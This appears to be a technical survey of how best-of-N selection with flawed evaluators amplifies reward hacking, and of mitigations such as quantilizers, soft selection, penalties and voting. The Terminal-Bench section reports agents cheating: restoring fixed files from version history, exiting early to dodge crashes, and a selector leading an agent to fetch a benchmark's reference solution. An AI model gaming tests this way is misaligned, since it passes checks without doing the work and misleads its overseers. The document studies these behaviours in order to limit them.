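Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking*, counted one unwanted behaviour, breaking a safety rule, in a simulated robot arm. The arm was controlled by $\pi_{0.5}$, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The tasks came from LIBERO-Safety, a benchmark in which the robot must handle objects without gripping them wrongly or touching obstacles or simulated human hands. They used 60 cases, covering 20 instructions at three levels of difficulty.

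At each decision the model proposed N short sequences of movements, with N between 1 and 75. The evaluator simulated five steps of each sequence and scored it, half for safety and half for progress on the task. The robot then carried out the sequence with the highest score. Because the real environment was itself a simulation, the evaluator could predict those five steps exactly. Khattar and colleagues then introduced three kinds of error into the evaluator only. One added random noise of about 10 centimetres to the predicted positions of objects, another made the simulated arm respond too weakly to commands, and the third made it respond too strongly.

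The table shows the results over ten runs of each case. *Safe completion* means that the robot finished the task and broke no rule.

| Evaluator | Safe completion | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No selection (N = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| Perfect, N = 75 | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Position noise, N = 75 | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm too weak, N = 75 | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm too strong, N = 75 | 47.8% | 9.5% |
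| All three errors pooled, N = 75 | 47.0% | 9.1% |

Selection with a faulty evaluator did not make the robot less safe overall. The pooled violation rate fell from 10.3% to 9.1%, although with 600 runs at $N=1$ a difference this small could easily be chance. Selection with a perfect evaluator more than halved the rate, so the faulty evaluator's errors removed most of the safety benefit that selection could have brought.

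Some groups of tasks did get worse as N grew:

| Tasks and evaluator error | N | Safe completion | Violations | Runs per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working near people, hardest level; arm too strong | 30 → 75 | 82% → 70% | 10% → 18% | 50 |
| Avoiding obstacles, easiest level; arm too strong | 30 → 50 | 34% → 14% | 4% → 16% | 50 |
| Handing over a soda can; position noise | 5 → 75 | 50% → 10% | 0% → 0% | 10 |
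| Placing a banana; arm too weak | 5 → 50 | 60% → 20% | 40% → 80% | 10 |
| Placing a frying pan; position noise | 5 → 75 | 10% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 10 |

Khattar and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these groups after seeing the results, so the table is weak evidence about tasks in general. In the soda case, successes fell from five in ten runs to one in ten. If the true success rate had not changed, a fall at least that large would still happen about 7% of the time, and it could have appeared in any of 60 cases and three kinds of error. In a comparison that ran each case 18 times instead of ten, safe completion near people still fell, from 77% to 64%, but the obstacle result was weaker. Other curves fell and then rose again.

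The frying-pan task shows the mechanism most clearly. Between $N=5$ and $N=75$, the evaluator's average score for the chosen movements rose from 0.12 to 0.20, while their score in the accurate simulator fell from 0.004 to slightly below zero. The robot almost never finished the task at any $N$, but with the perfect evaluator its success rate reached 100%. The noise gave some useless movements high scores, and a larger pool contained more of them.

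### Unsafe choices that the evaluator accepts or misses

Khattar and colleagues distinguish two ways the system can choose an unsafe movement. In an *accepted unsafe choice*, the evaluator predicts the violation, but the movement's progress score outweighs the safety penalty. This can happen even with a perfect evaluator, because it results from the weights the designer chose. In a *missed unsafe choice*, the evaluator fails to predict the violation. Changing the weights can prevent accepted unsafe choices, but it does not make the evaluator better at predicting violations.

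To count missed choices separately, they applied a stricter rule called *safety-first selection*. It discards every movement the evaluator predicts to be unsafe, then takes the remaining one with the highest progress score, so any unsafe movement it picks is one the evaluator wrongly predicted to be safe. They used decisions saved from runs at $N=75$ with position noise, on the 40 easier cases, and applied the rule to the first 5, 10, 30, 50 or 75 candidates. This is the same-pool test from the start of this section, applied to single decisions. The number of decisions with a missed unsafe choice rose from 95 at $N=5$ to 161 at $N=75$.

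The 60 cases produced about 20,000 decisions at $N=75$, so the 40 cases probably produced around 13,000. On that estimate, missed choices rose from roughly 0.7% of decisions to 1.2%. This increase is far below the fifteenfold maximum for going from 5 candidates to 75, but it happened under a rule designed to avoid unsafe movements.

Part of the rise may come from how Khattar and colleagues counted. At $N=5$, the rule found no movement that looked safe in 268 decisions and chose nothing, and they left these decisions out. At $N=75$, it always found one. The 66 additional missed choices could in principle all come from those 268 decisions, which were probably the most dangerous situations. Counting only decisions with an apparently safe candidate at every $N$ would settle this. Either way, with the larger pool the rule acted in situations where it had found nothing that looked safe among five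 candidates. Khattar and colleagues did not test whether stopping in those situations would have been safe.

The other two errors showed the same trend, this time in separate runs at each N. Missed choices rose from 17 to 50 when the evaluator's arm was too weak and from 16 to 42 when it was too strong. Safety-first selection would not have removed these missed choices, since the evaluator had already rated those movements safe.

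These counts are consistent with the small overall fall in violations. A larger pool contains more movements that really are safe, so the system has less need to accept a predicted violation. But the system also finds more movements that only look safe. With a faulty evaluator, the two effects nearly cancelled out.

### What softer selection changed for the robot

Khattar and colleagues also tried soft selection, keeping N at 75. They selected each candidate with probability proportional to $e^{\beta \hat R/\sigma}$, where $\hat R$ is its proxy score, $\sigma$ is the typical spread of scores at one decision, and $\beta$ sets how strongly selection favors high scores. At $\beta=0$ every candidate is equally likely, and a very large $\beta$ gives ordinary best-of-N.

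When the arm was too weak, the best setting, $\beta=16$, raised safe completion from 48.7% with best-of-N to 53.0% and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. When the arm was too strong, $\beta=8$ raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% and cut violations from 9.5% to 7.2%. The gains under position noise were smaller. At $\beta=2$, safe completion rose from 44.5% to 45.8% and violations fell from 9.8% to 8.2%. No single value was best for both measures under all three errors, and very soft selection ($\beta=0.5$) lost most of the benefit. These figures slightly overstate the gains, because the team picked the best of four settings on the same cases used to measure them.

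Soft selection with two of the faulty evaluators completed slightly more tasks safely than best-of-N with the perfect evaluator, which completed 49.8% safely. The gap is within sampling error, but if it is real, a likely reason is that the perfect evaluator scores only the next five steps. A movement can score very well over those steps and still leave the robot badly placed for the rest of the task, so soft selection could help even when the simulation is exact.

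They also used saved decisions to refit the weights on safety and progress for each kind of error. For the hardest tasks near people, with the arm too strong, this reversed the decline. Safe completion rose from 80% at $N=30$ to 86% at $N=75$, and violations fell from 6% to 4%. Across all 57 cases left out of the fitting, the gain was small, from 52.3% to 53.9%. With the arm too weak, the new weights lowered safe completion from 54.2% to 48.8% and raised violations from 3.2% to 5.1%. Under position noise, the procedure set the weight on safety to exactly zero, presumably because the noisy safety scores were of little use. Safe completions and violations both rose.

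### Agents whose selector did not favour cheating

Bhandari and colleagues provide the best evidence against amplification. In their system, one model proposes four or eight actions at every turn and a second model picks one. They ran it four times on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of work in a computer terminal, with two proposing models and two selectors. Selection raised the pass rate from 73% to 77–78% for the stronger proposing model and from 48% to 53–55% for the weaker one.

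To check whether cheating explained the gains, they had another language model examine all 2,300 passing attempts. It worked as an agent with access to the task's files, hidden tests, reference solution and the full record of the attempt. It counted tampering with the tests, copying the reference solution and fetching the answer from the internet as hacks, but not installing packages or reading documentation.

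| | Passing attempts | Reward hacks | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 430 | 4 | 0.93% |
| Four proposals per turn | 931 | 9 | 0.97% |
| Eight proposals per turn | 939 | 4 | 0.43% |
| All attempts with selection | 1,870 | 13 | 0.70% |

The rate was slightly lower with selection than without, and no setting differed significantly from its baseline. But 17 hacks are too few to rule out a threefold increase. If selection multiplies the rate by $r$, each hack falls in the selected group with probability $1870r/(1870r+430)$. Since 13 of the 17 hacks were in that group, the 95% interval for this probability is about 50% to 93%, which corresponds to $r$ between about 0.23 and 3.1.

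If selection doubled a base rate of 0.93%, a study of this size would find a significant difference only about one time in five. If selection tripled the rate, the study would find one about two times in three. Both figures assume that the attempts are independent, but 11 of the 17 hacks came from four tasks, so the real chances are probably lower.

The study gives much better evidence of how often hacks occurred than of whether selection raised or lowered the rate. It found 13 hacks in 1,870 attempts, which puts the rate among selected, passing attempts below about 1.2% if the detector missed few. Someone deciding whether to use this system on similar tasks would still learn that hacks were rare.

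Attempts with selection were also shorter, averaging about 38 turns compared with 67. If an agent has some chance of cheating at each turn, a shorter run gives it fewer opportunities. Across all attempts, including failed ones, hacks per turn were roughly 45% more common with selection. That difference is well within the statistical uncertainty, but selection could still raise the chance of cheating at each turn while leaving the rate per attempt unchanged.

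Most of the hacks exploited the environment. Three attempts to repair a security flaw restored the corrected file from the project's version history. In another task, three programs exited early so the code that would have crashed never ran. Only four of the 17 hacks fetched an answer from outside, and in one, on the task mteb-retrieve, the selector itself led the agent to the answer. At turn 21 the selector chose an action that tried to reach the benchmark's public code repository, on the reasoning that the source code probably defined the expected answer. Over the following turns it kept choosing actions that downloaded the repository and read the reference solution.

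A single case is weak evidence of frequency, but in this one, choices that each looked like progress compounded over several turns. Bhandari and colleagues suggest that a selector judging actions only by progress can favour such shortcuts when the task is ambiguous. *EvilGenie* supports this, as every coding agent in its main comparison cheated far more often on the 9 ambiguous problems than on the 145 clear ones, although 9 is a small sample. A benchmark made mostly of clear tasks may therefore understate how often agents cheat when a user's request is vague.

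### Why the results differ

The studies put selectors in very different positions.

| Study | Information given to the selector | What it selects for | N | How common the unwanted result is without selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cobbe and colleagues | A finished solution | Probability of being right | Past 400 | Wrong answers, about 79% |
| Gao and colleagues | A finished answer | Predicted human preference | Up to 60,000 | Not measured; average quality only |
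| Khattar and colleagues | A forecast of the next five steps | Safety and progress, as a number | 5 to 75 | Violations, 10.3% of runs |
| Bhandari and colleagues | The history and the proposed actions | Correct, genuine progress | 4 or 8 per turn | Hacks, 0.9% of passing attempts |

Access to the final score probably matters most. In the coding example, the system runs the visible tests and keeps whatever passes, so a fake solution that passes gets the same credit as a real one. Bhandari and colleagues' selector doesn't have access to the final score. It reads the history and the proposed commands before any of them runs, and the hidden tests run only after the attempt ends. A command that would fool those tests is therefore no more likely to be selected unless it also looks like good work. The selector also doesn't see the proposing model's private reasoning, so it can't be swayed by a persuasive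 argument for a shortcut there.

Its instructions differ too. The prompt asks for genuine progress, with a preference for verifiable steps and a penalty for finishing too early. The evaluators in the other studies produce a number, and the system takes the highest one regardless of why it is high. Bhandari and colleagues did not try other instructions, so nobody knows how much the wording contributed.

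However, their selector was far from neutral. They compared its choices with random picks from the same proposals, which is the pool-versus-selected test applied to a single turn. The selector chose actions that edited files, ran tests or installed packages more often than chance, and actions that only read files less often. The share of whole attempts that got stuck repeating a failed command fell by 14 to 18 percentage points, from 24% for one proposing model and 42% for the other. The system thus changed common behaviour strongly in the instructed direction, but showed no clear effect on a rare behaviour that it was not instructed to produce.

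The small N explains less than it first seems to. Four or eight proposals is far fewer than 400 solutions, but the selector chooses about 38 times per attempt, and its preferences compound when a tendency needs several steps. The low base rate probably matters more. If fewer than one attempt in a hundred contains a hack, then at nearly every turn none of the proposals leads towards one, and even a selector that strongly prefers cheating cannot choose it. In the robot study, by contrast, one run in ten broke a rule without any selection.

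Agents that improve one program over a long search are in between. In *SpecBench*, agents repeatedly see the results of the visible tests, and the gap between visible and hidden results never disappeared during the search. The typical gap widened with longer searches under two of the search strategies. Under a third, which kept the best version so far, the typical gap was flatter but stayed above zero. More search steps give an agent more chances to improve its honest solution, but also more chances to find a hack that passes the visible tests.

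*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* found that hacking instead declined when the system selected among rewritten versions of an agent. The paper measured this on 38 test cases in which agents had to write faster code for graphics processors. A reference agent, AIDE-human, hacked on 39% of them. These tasks were not part of the benchmark that supplied the selection grade, and the paper found no sign that the selected agents had exploited that grade. If hacking did not raise the grade, selection gave it no advantage. The paper does not identify which rewrites lowered the rate, and with 38 cases, the 95% interval for the reference agent's rate alone is roughly 24% to 57%.

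No experiment has yet changed these factors one at a time. An engineer could do so by giving three selectors the same proposals, generated at each turn by a system like Bhandari and colleagues'. The first selector would get the original instructions, the second would get those instructions plus the current visible test results, and the third would be told only to maximise the number of tests passed. If the third picks far more steps towards a hack than the other two, the instructions are responsible. To collect enough hacks to measure the difference, the engineer would need tasks on which the proposing model already cheats fairly often.

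## Choosing how hard to select

Once a designer knows that an evaluator favours an unwanted tendency, the easiest thing to change is how strongly the system selects. The designer can change the number of candidates, or change the rule that picks the winner, such as by choosing at random among several high scorers.

### When a finite number of candidates is best

Suppose 1% of a coding model's attempts are fake solutions, which the evaluator ranks first. Another 10% are correct solutions, which it ranks next, and the other 89% fail. Count each correct solution as a gain of 1 and each fake as a loss of $L$. Best-of-N returns a fake whenever it draws one, and a correct solution when it draws at least one of those and no fakes. Its average value per task is

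$$V(N)=\left(0.99^N-0.89^N\right)-L\left(1-0.99^N\right)$$

The first few candidates mostly add correct solutions, but later ones mostly add fakes because the system has usually found a correct solution by then.

| Loss from a fake, $L$ | Best N | Correct solutions returned | Fakes returned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 73% | 21% |
| 1 | 17 | 71% | 16% |
| 4 | 8 | 53% | 8% |
| 10 | 1 | 10% | 1% |

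With $L=4$, a system that drew 23 candidates would do more harm than good. With $L=10$, a single call would only break even. Counting the compute each candidate uses lowers the best $N$ further. The optimal numbers of attempts that Stroebl and colleagues found were small because of the same trade-off, with wrong answers in place of fakes.

The general condition depends on how true quality varies with the score. Let $r(u)$ be the average true quality of outputs at position $u$ on the line of scores from 0 to 1. The rate at which the selected output improves as N grows is

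$$\int_0^1 r'(u)\,u^N(-\ln u)\,du$$

Here $r'(u)$ is the slope of quality against score, and the remaining factor is a weight that peaks at $u=e^{-1/N}$. This is the 37th percentile for one candidate, the 90th for 10 and the 99th for 100. Adding candidates therefore helps as long as quality still rises with score around that point.

Suppose quality rises with the score up to position $c$ and falls after it. Dividing the integral by $c^N$ leaves its sign unchanged and turns $u^N$ into $(u/c)^N$. As $N$ grows, this factor shrinks where quality is rising and grows where quality is falling, so the divided integral decreases. Its sign can therefore change at most once, from positive to negative, which means average quality has at most one peak.

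This is the case that matters in the theorem by Khalaf and colleagues on the inevitability of reward hacking. They state the theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too broad, as the earlier example of a tendency whose rate turned twice shows. The conclusion holds if quality turns at most once as the score rises. They name four possible patterns: steady improvement, improvement followed by decline, decline followed by improvement, and immediate decline. They say the slopes of quality at the very lowest and very highest scores determine which one occurs. The slope at the top decides what happens at large N, but the slope at the bottom matters little, because even a single draw can have any score. A designer can instead check whether picking the higher-scoring of two candidates gives better quality than taking one at random. If it does, and the very highest scorers are worse than those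 just below them, over-optimisation is inevitable at large enough N, and the best N is finite.

### Finding the best number from a labelled pool

The formula for reusing a pool of candidates, from the previous section, can also estimate the best N. The designer needs to give each labelled candidate a value instead of a 0 or 1:

1. Draw a pool of candidates for each of many tasks, and score and label them.
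2. Give each candidate a value, such as 1 for a correct solution, $-L$ for a fake and 0 for a failure.
3. On half of the tasks, use the formula to calculate the average value at each N, and subtract the cost of drawing N candidates.
4. Choose the N with the highest result, or a smaller one if the curve is nearly flat.
5. Estimate the value at that N on the other half of the tasks.

The last step is needed because the highest point on a noisy curve is usually higher than the true value there. When the curve is flat, a smaller N is better because it uses less compute and lowers the limit on amplification.

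As in the earlier test, the pool should be several times larger than the largest $N$. With 500 labelled outputs for a task, only about five are in the top 1%, and those few outputs mostly determine the result at $N=100$.

The same N may also be wrong for many tasks. If correct solutions in the example made up 1% of attempts instead of 10%, a single call with $L=1$ would only break even, and more candidates would make things worse. The designer could lower N on tasks where few candidates pass.

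### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, a rule that fixes the strength of selection in advance. It ranks the actions in some trusted distribution by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$, such as the top 10%. Taylor's example of a trusted distribution is the actions a person might take, weighted by how likely the person is to take them. MIRI announced the work in *New paper* (2015), and Taylor presented it in 2016.

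Let $D(y)$ be the probability of output $y$ in the trusted distribution and $Q(y)$ its probability under the quantilizer. Outputs above the cutoff have $Q(y)=D(y)/q$, outputs below it have $Q(y)=0$, and an output at the cutoff is somewhere in between. So $Q(y)$ is never more than $D(y)/q$. If each output does some harm $h(y)$, which is zero or positive, then

$$\sum_y Q(y)h(y)\le\frac1q\sum_y D(y)h(y)$$

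The expected harm is therefore at most $1/q$ times the expected harm from a single unselected output, no matter how badly the score measures what the designer wants. By the same argument, the expected harm from best-of-N is at most $N$ times that of a single unselected output, so best-of-10 and a quantilizer with $q=0.1$ have the same upper bound.

A system can apply the rule to a language model by drawing 100 candidates, keeping the ten with the highest scores and returning one of them at random. Each kept candidate has a one in ten chance of being returned, so the expected harm is at most a tenth of the expected total across all 100 candidates, which is ten times the base harm.

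Adding candidates raises the limit on amplification for best-of-n, but not for picking at random from a fixed top fraction. With 1,000 candidates, best-of-n has a 1,000-fold limit. Picking at random from the top 100 still has a tenfold limit, and the larger pool only makes the cutoff more accurate. MIRI reports Taylor's proof that quantilizing is optimal among strategies with the same limit on harm. With a tenfold limit, a quantilizer's output is at the 95th percentile of scores on average, compared with the 91st for best-of-10.

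But a quantilizer can also come closer to its limit. If 1% of outputs show a tendency and those outputs always rank highest, a quantilizer that picks from exactly the top 1% returns one every time, while best-of-100 does so 63% of the time. To avoid this, the designer can choose $q$ based on the tendency's base rate. If 3,000 samples with no fakes put the rate of fakes below 0.1%, then $q=0.1$ keeps fakes below 1% of returned outputs.

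Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, splits true performance into the proxy score and a hidden part that the score misses. If the hidden part is never positive and averages no worse than $-k$ in the trusted distribution, a quantilizer's average true performance is at least its average proxy score minus $k/q$. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this guarantee is $1-q/2-k/q$, which is highest at $q=\sqrt{2k}$. For $k=0.005$, the best choice is $q=0.1$, with a guarantee of 0.90, compared with about 0.50 for a single unselected output.

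### What the guarantee needs

The guarantee is only useful if the trusted distribution is safe. If 20% of a model's outputs are harmful, a tenfold limit on amplification allows every returned output to be harmful. A coding model whose training rewarded it for fooling weak tests may produce harmful outputs this often on hard tasks.

MIRI also notes that quantilizers do badly in repeated games and when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value. If a system quantilizes at every turn an agent takes, the limits on amplification multiply across turns, as they do for best-of-N. With $q=0.1$, a harmful sequence that needs three favourable choices can become 1,000 times as likely.

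The proof also assumes that harm is never negative. Suppose an agent sometimes backs up a user's files before editing them, and the score doesn't count this. In the trusted distribution, the benefit of the backups may offset the harm of occasional bad edits. A quantilizer could keep the bad edits and lose the backups, so its net harm could be much more than $1/q$ times that of the trusted distribution.

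Carey works out which strategy has the best guarantee when hidden benefits, hidden losses, or both are unlimited. If only hidden losses are unlimited, quantilizing has the best guarantee. If only hidden benefits are unlimited, either the highest-scoring action or a random draw from the trusted distribution does. If both are unlimited, only the random draw has any guarantee.

Carey also tested the idea on three simulated tasks. One program learned to drive a car out of a valley, with its distance to the right as the proxy score. Another learned to hop, with a forward lean as the score. The third played video pinball, where the designer disapproved of trapping the ball between two bumpers to collect points. The quantilizers learned to imitate the highest-scoring human attempts. In all three tasks they did better than programs trained to maximise the proxy score, which exploited its flaws. But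 only the hopping program that learned from the top 1% of attempts clearly beat imitation of all the human attempts. In the driving and pinball tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation, even though the guarantee applied only to pinball. The proof leaves out the errors that come from learning from a handful of recorded attempts.

### Soft selection and a random number of candidates

*Soft best-of-N*, the rule that reduced violations in the robot study, picks one of N candidates at random, each with probability proportional to $e^{\beta s}$, where $s$ is its proxy score and a larger $\beta$ means stronger selection. The rule is appealing because weighting every possible output by $e^{\beta s}$ gives the highest average proxy score for a given KL divergence from the original model. Calculating those weights for every output is impossible, so soft best-of-N approximates them with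 a sample.

Soft best-of-N has two settings to choose, N and $\beta$. Khalaf and colleagues propose *Best-of-Poisson*, which has one:

1. Draw a random number $n'$ from a Poisson distribution with average $\mu$.
2. Draw $n'+1$ candidates from the model.
3. Return the one with the highest score.

If scores are scaled so that a single call's score $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1, the returned output's score has density $(\mu u+1)e^{\mu(u-1)}$. Its KL divergence is within 0.007 of the lowest possible for the same average proxy score. The average number of candidates, $\mu+1$, can be any value above one, so a designer can select more gently than best-of-2. The density is highest at $u=1$, where it equals $\mu+1$, so selection can make a tendency at most $\mu+1$ times as common.

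To choose the setting for any of these rules, Khalaf and colleagues developed an algorithm called HedgeTune. It needs a one-time set of outputs that have both proxy scores and true scores, which might come from a more expensive judge. It then works as follows:

1. Replace each proxy score by its position $u$ between 0 and 1 in the set.
2. Write the density of the returned output as a function of the setting. For best-of-N this is $Nu^{N-1}$.
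3. Use the true scores to estimate how fast average true quality changes as the setting increases. For best-of-N, this is $\int r(u)(1+N\ln u)u^{N-1}du$.
4. Search for the setting at which this rate is zero. For best-of-N, round it to a whole number.

Soft best-of-N keeps N fixed, and the algorithm adjusts $\beta$. The rate at which expected true quality changes with $\beta$ reaches zero when a higher proxy score no longer goes with higher true quality among the candidates in a pool, weighted by their chances of being returned. A zero can also mark the lowest point of the curve or one of several peaks. Calculating the whole curve takes little extra work and avoids mistaking such a point for the best $\beta$.

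Khalaf and colleagues first tested these ideas on a deliberately flawed evaluator. A small language model wrote 60,000 responses to one summarisation prompt. The proxy score equalled the true score except among the top 5% of responses, where higher proxy scores meant lower true scores. With about 50 or more candidates, soft best-of-N with the best $\beta$ had about 10% higher true scores than ordinary best-of-N. With 50 candidates, ordinary best-of-N returns a response from that top 5% in 92% of cases. The gain depends on how they built the flaw into the evaluator, so it may not carry over to real evaluators.

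They then used trained reward models as evaluators, with a larger reward model supplying the true scores. Where true quality rose and then fell as selection got stronger, tuned soft selection reached the peak without the later decline. Where the evaluator disagreed with the true score throughout, the best setting was $\beta=0$, meaning no selection at all.

### Penalising unusual answers

The rules so far use only the score. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, also estimate how reliable the score is. They argue that a reward model is reliable on typical answers, but that drawing many candidates turns up unusual answers with misleadingly high scores. Their method, *caution*, lowers the scores of such answers.

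They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on a set of ordinary answers, which need no labels. The network predicts well on answers like those in its training set and badly on others. The system then ranks each candidate by

$$\text{proxy score}-\lambda\times\text{prediction error}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. To test this, Yu and colleagues drew up to 512 answers per question from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, and also tested it on harder maths and on BigBench-Hard, a varied set of reasoning tasks. The table gives the highest accuracy at any N, followed by the accuracy at 512.

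| Ranking method | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy score | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Score with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

The penalty removed most of the decline on GSM8K. On the two harder sets, choosing the most typical answer without the reward model worked best, which suggests the reward model made selection worse there. A designer can check for this by also testing selection with the penalty alone.

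In one example, a wordy, wrong answer to a question about laundry had the highest proxy score of 1,000 candidates, but fell to 996th with the penalty. It also ignored the required format for the final answer, so part of the gain from the penalty may come from rejecting answers in the wrong format, which a simple program could also do.

Yu and colleagues did not test deliberate cheating. If the coding model's ordinary outputs include fake solutions, the predictor may learn to treat them as typical. The penalty also has no guarantee like a quantilizer's. *When to use quantilization*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that an agent maximising a mixture of score and familiarity still tends to settle on a single action, whose loss can be unlimited. With N candidates the N-fold limit still applies, but the penalty doesn't lower it.

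### Voting among several winners

If best-of-N returns the right answer to a question 60% of the time and various wrong answers otherwise, running it many times and taking the most common answer would nearly always be right. Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues (2025), in *Majority of the Bests*, found a cheap way to do this with a single pool:

1. Draw N candidates and score them.
2. Pick $m$ of them at random, with replacement, and record the final answer of the one with the highest score.
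3. Repeat the second step thousands of times, which requires no further calls to the model.
4. Return the answer recorded most often.

The subsets have to be much smaller than the pool. If $m=N$, the top-scoring candidate appears in about 63% of the subsets and wins all of those, so the vote always agrees with ordinary best-of-N. Rakhsha and colleagues found that $m=\sqrt N$ worked nearly as well as the best choice of $m$.

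With 128 candidates, voting beat best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of model, evaluator and benchmark. On MATH-500 the gains ranged from 2.5 to 11.4 percentage points. In one combination, best-of-N solved 64% of the problems, a plain majority vote over all candidates 66%, and voting among winners 70%. On common-sense questions with the same models, voting scored 0.3 points lower than best-of-N, well within the margin of error.

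Voting returns the most likely result of best-of-$m$ nearly every time, even if that result is wrong. It also requires answers that a program can compare. Two correct programs rarely have identical text, so a coding system would first have to group programs by their outputs on a set of inputs.

### One fake solution in a hundred

To compare the rules on one task, suppose 1% of attempts are fake and always score highest, 19% are correct and score next highest, and 80% fail. For the vote, assume all correct programs count as one answer, all fakes as another and all failures as a third.

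| Rule | Fakes returned | Correct solutions returned |
|---|---|---|
| Single call | 1% | 19% |
| Best-of-10 | 10% | 80% |
| Best-of-100 | 63% | 37% |
| Random pick from the top 10 of 100 | 10% | 90% |
| Random pick from the top 20 of 100 | 5% | 87% |
| Soft best-of-100, $\beta=10$, scores from 0 to 1 | 9% | 77% |
| Best-of-Poisson, 10 candidates on average | 10% | 77% |
| Best-of-Poisson, 100 candidates on average | 63% | 37% |
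| Vote among best-of-10 winners, pool of 100 | about 0.03% | over 99.9% |

Compared with best-of-10, the quantilizer that picks from the top 20 returns half as many fakes and more correct solutions, but it needs ten times as many calls. Best-of-Poisson offers no protection by itself, and its results depend on the average number of calls the designer chooses.

Caution helps only if fakes look unusual enough for the penalty to rank them below the correct solutions. Best-of-100 then almost always returns a correct solution. Otherwise, it still returns a fake 63% of the time.

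Voting does best here because a typical pool contains one fake, which appears in only about a tenth of the subsets. It would do much worse if fakes were more common. With 10% of attempts fake and 19% still correct, voting would return a fake about 88% of the time, compared with 65% for a single best-of-10.

### When limiting bad tendencies also limits good ones

A selection rule that uses only the score holds back good tendencies as much as bad ones when the two are equally rare and score equally well. A quantilizer with $q=0.1$, for example, lets nothing become more than ten times as common, including brilliant solutions. Suppose 1% of attempts are fakes, another 1% are brilliant solutions, and the evaluator gives both the same top scores. Best-of-100 returns each 43% of the time, and the quantilizer returns each 10% of the time.

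The objection fails when good behaviour is more common. A behaviour that appears in 19% of outputs can become only about five times as common before it makes up all of them, so a tenfold limit doesn't restrict it. The same limit still holds a 1% tendency to 10%. In general, a limit of $1/q$ restricts only tendencies with base rates below $q$. *When to use quantilization* similarly argues that the method is useful when some actions are fairly common and also much better than average.

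On hard tasks, correct solutions may be as rare as fakes, and the limit then prevents the system from reliably finding correct ones. Caution and voting use more than the score, but they do not remove this problem because both favour what the model usually does. Suppose 1% of attempts are correct and rank first, no attempts are fake, and the rest all give the same wrong answer. Best-of-100 returns the correct answer 63% of the time, while voting among best-of-10 winners returns it less than 0.01% of the time. Rakhsha and colleagues saw a milder version of this, in which moving from best-of-N to the smaller subsets lost the most accuracy on questions where the evaluator was accurate and the model rarely found the right answer.

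## Strengthening the evaluator

Selecting less aggressively limits the damage a biased evaluator can do, but a designer can also reduce the bias itself. A filter multiplies a tendency's odds by the selection ratio, so halving the evaluator's acceptance rate for fakes halves their odds among accepted outputs. Lowering the retry limit on a single task, by contrast, leaves their share of those outputs unchanged.

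The number of candidates affects best-of-N, but reducing N sacrifices more than improving the evaluator does. Suppose the evaluator always ranks fakes first on the hard problem where 1% of attempts are correct and 1% are fake.

| System | Fakes returned | Correct solutions returned |
|---|---|---|
| Best-of-100 | 63% | 23% |
| Best-of-10 | 10% | 9% |
| Best-of-100, after a check that rejects 90% of fakes | 10% | 57% |

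Unlike drawing fewer candidates, which removes both fakes and correct solutions, the extra check removes only fakes, so correct solutions that would have lost to a fake now win. The check also helps a filter with up to 100 attempts. The filter now rejects most of the fakes it would have stopped at, which raises the share of tasks on which it delivers a correct solution from 43% to 61%.

The extra check also has to accept correct solutions. If it rejects 90% of fakes and accepts every correct solution, the odds of a fake fall tenfold, and fakes make up 9% of what the filter delivers. If it also rejects half of the correct solutions, the odds fall only fivefold, and fakes make up 17%.

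### When the second check shares the first one's errors

Suppose the model tries to cheat in 100 of 1,000 attempts at the hard problem. The visible tests catch 90 of these, for example because the model copied a stored answer wrongly, and the other 10 pass along with 10 correct solutions. The designer adds a language-model judge that reads the code, accepts every correct solution and catches 90 of the 100 cheating attempts. The judge helps only if it catches some of the 10 that pass the tests.

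| Cheating attempts the judge catches | Fakes that pass both checks | Fakes among accepted solutions |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of the 10 that passed the tests (independent errors) | 1 | 9% |
| 5 of the 10 | 5 | 33% |
| None of the 10 (fully shared errors) | 10 | 50% |

In the last row, the judge catches exactly the attempts that the tests already caught, so it adds nothing despite its 90% catch rate. The designer should therefore measure a new check's catch rate on candidates that have passed the existing checks.

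*Odds Law* proves a related limit. Combining any number of checks that all use the same evidence cannot beat the best single decision based on that evidence. A second judge reading the same code may add very little, but running the code on new inputs produces evidence that neither judge had.

If a wrong answer fools most of a panel at once, that is one sign that the judges share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine language-model judges had an average error correlation of 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. By the effective-sample formula used earlier for repeated games, a panel of any size with that correlation is equivalent to at most 2.6 independent votes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges were equivalent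 to about 3.5 independent votes, and varying the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors.

A system can also return nothing when its checks leave too much doubt. *Odds Law* gives a rule for returning an answer only if the probability that it is right exceeds $1-c_{\text{none}}/c_{\text{wrong}}$, where $c_{\text{none}}$ is the harm from returning nothing and $c_{\text{wrong}}$ is the harm from returning a wrong answer. If a fake does ten times as much harm as no answer, the threshold is 90%. The accepted solutions in the first row of the table have a 91% probability of being right, just above the threshold, and those in the other rows fall below it.

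### Hidden tests and proof checkers

Hidden tests run a program on inputs the model has never seen, so they are good at catching stored answers. On the clear problems in *EvilGenie*, no outright hack passed every hidden test. This finding does not cover heuristic solutions, which use a rough rule instead of a full solution and may pass. *EvilGenie* suggests running hidden tests first to reduce calls to a more expensive model judge. Hidden tests lose their value if the system shows the model which ones failed, because the model can then store those answers too.

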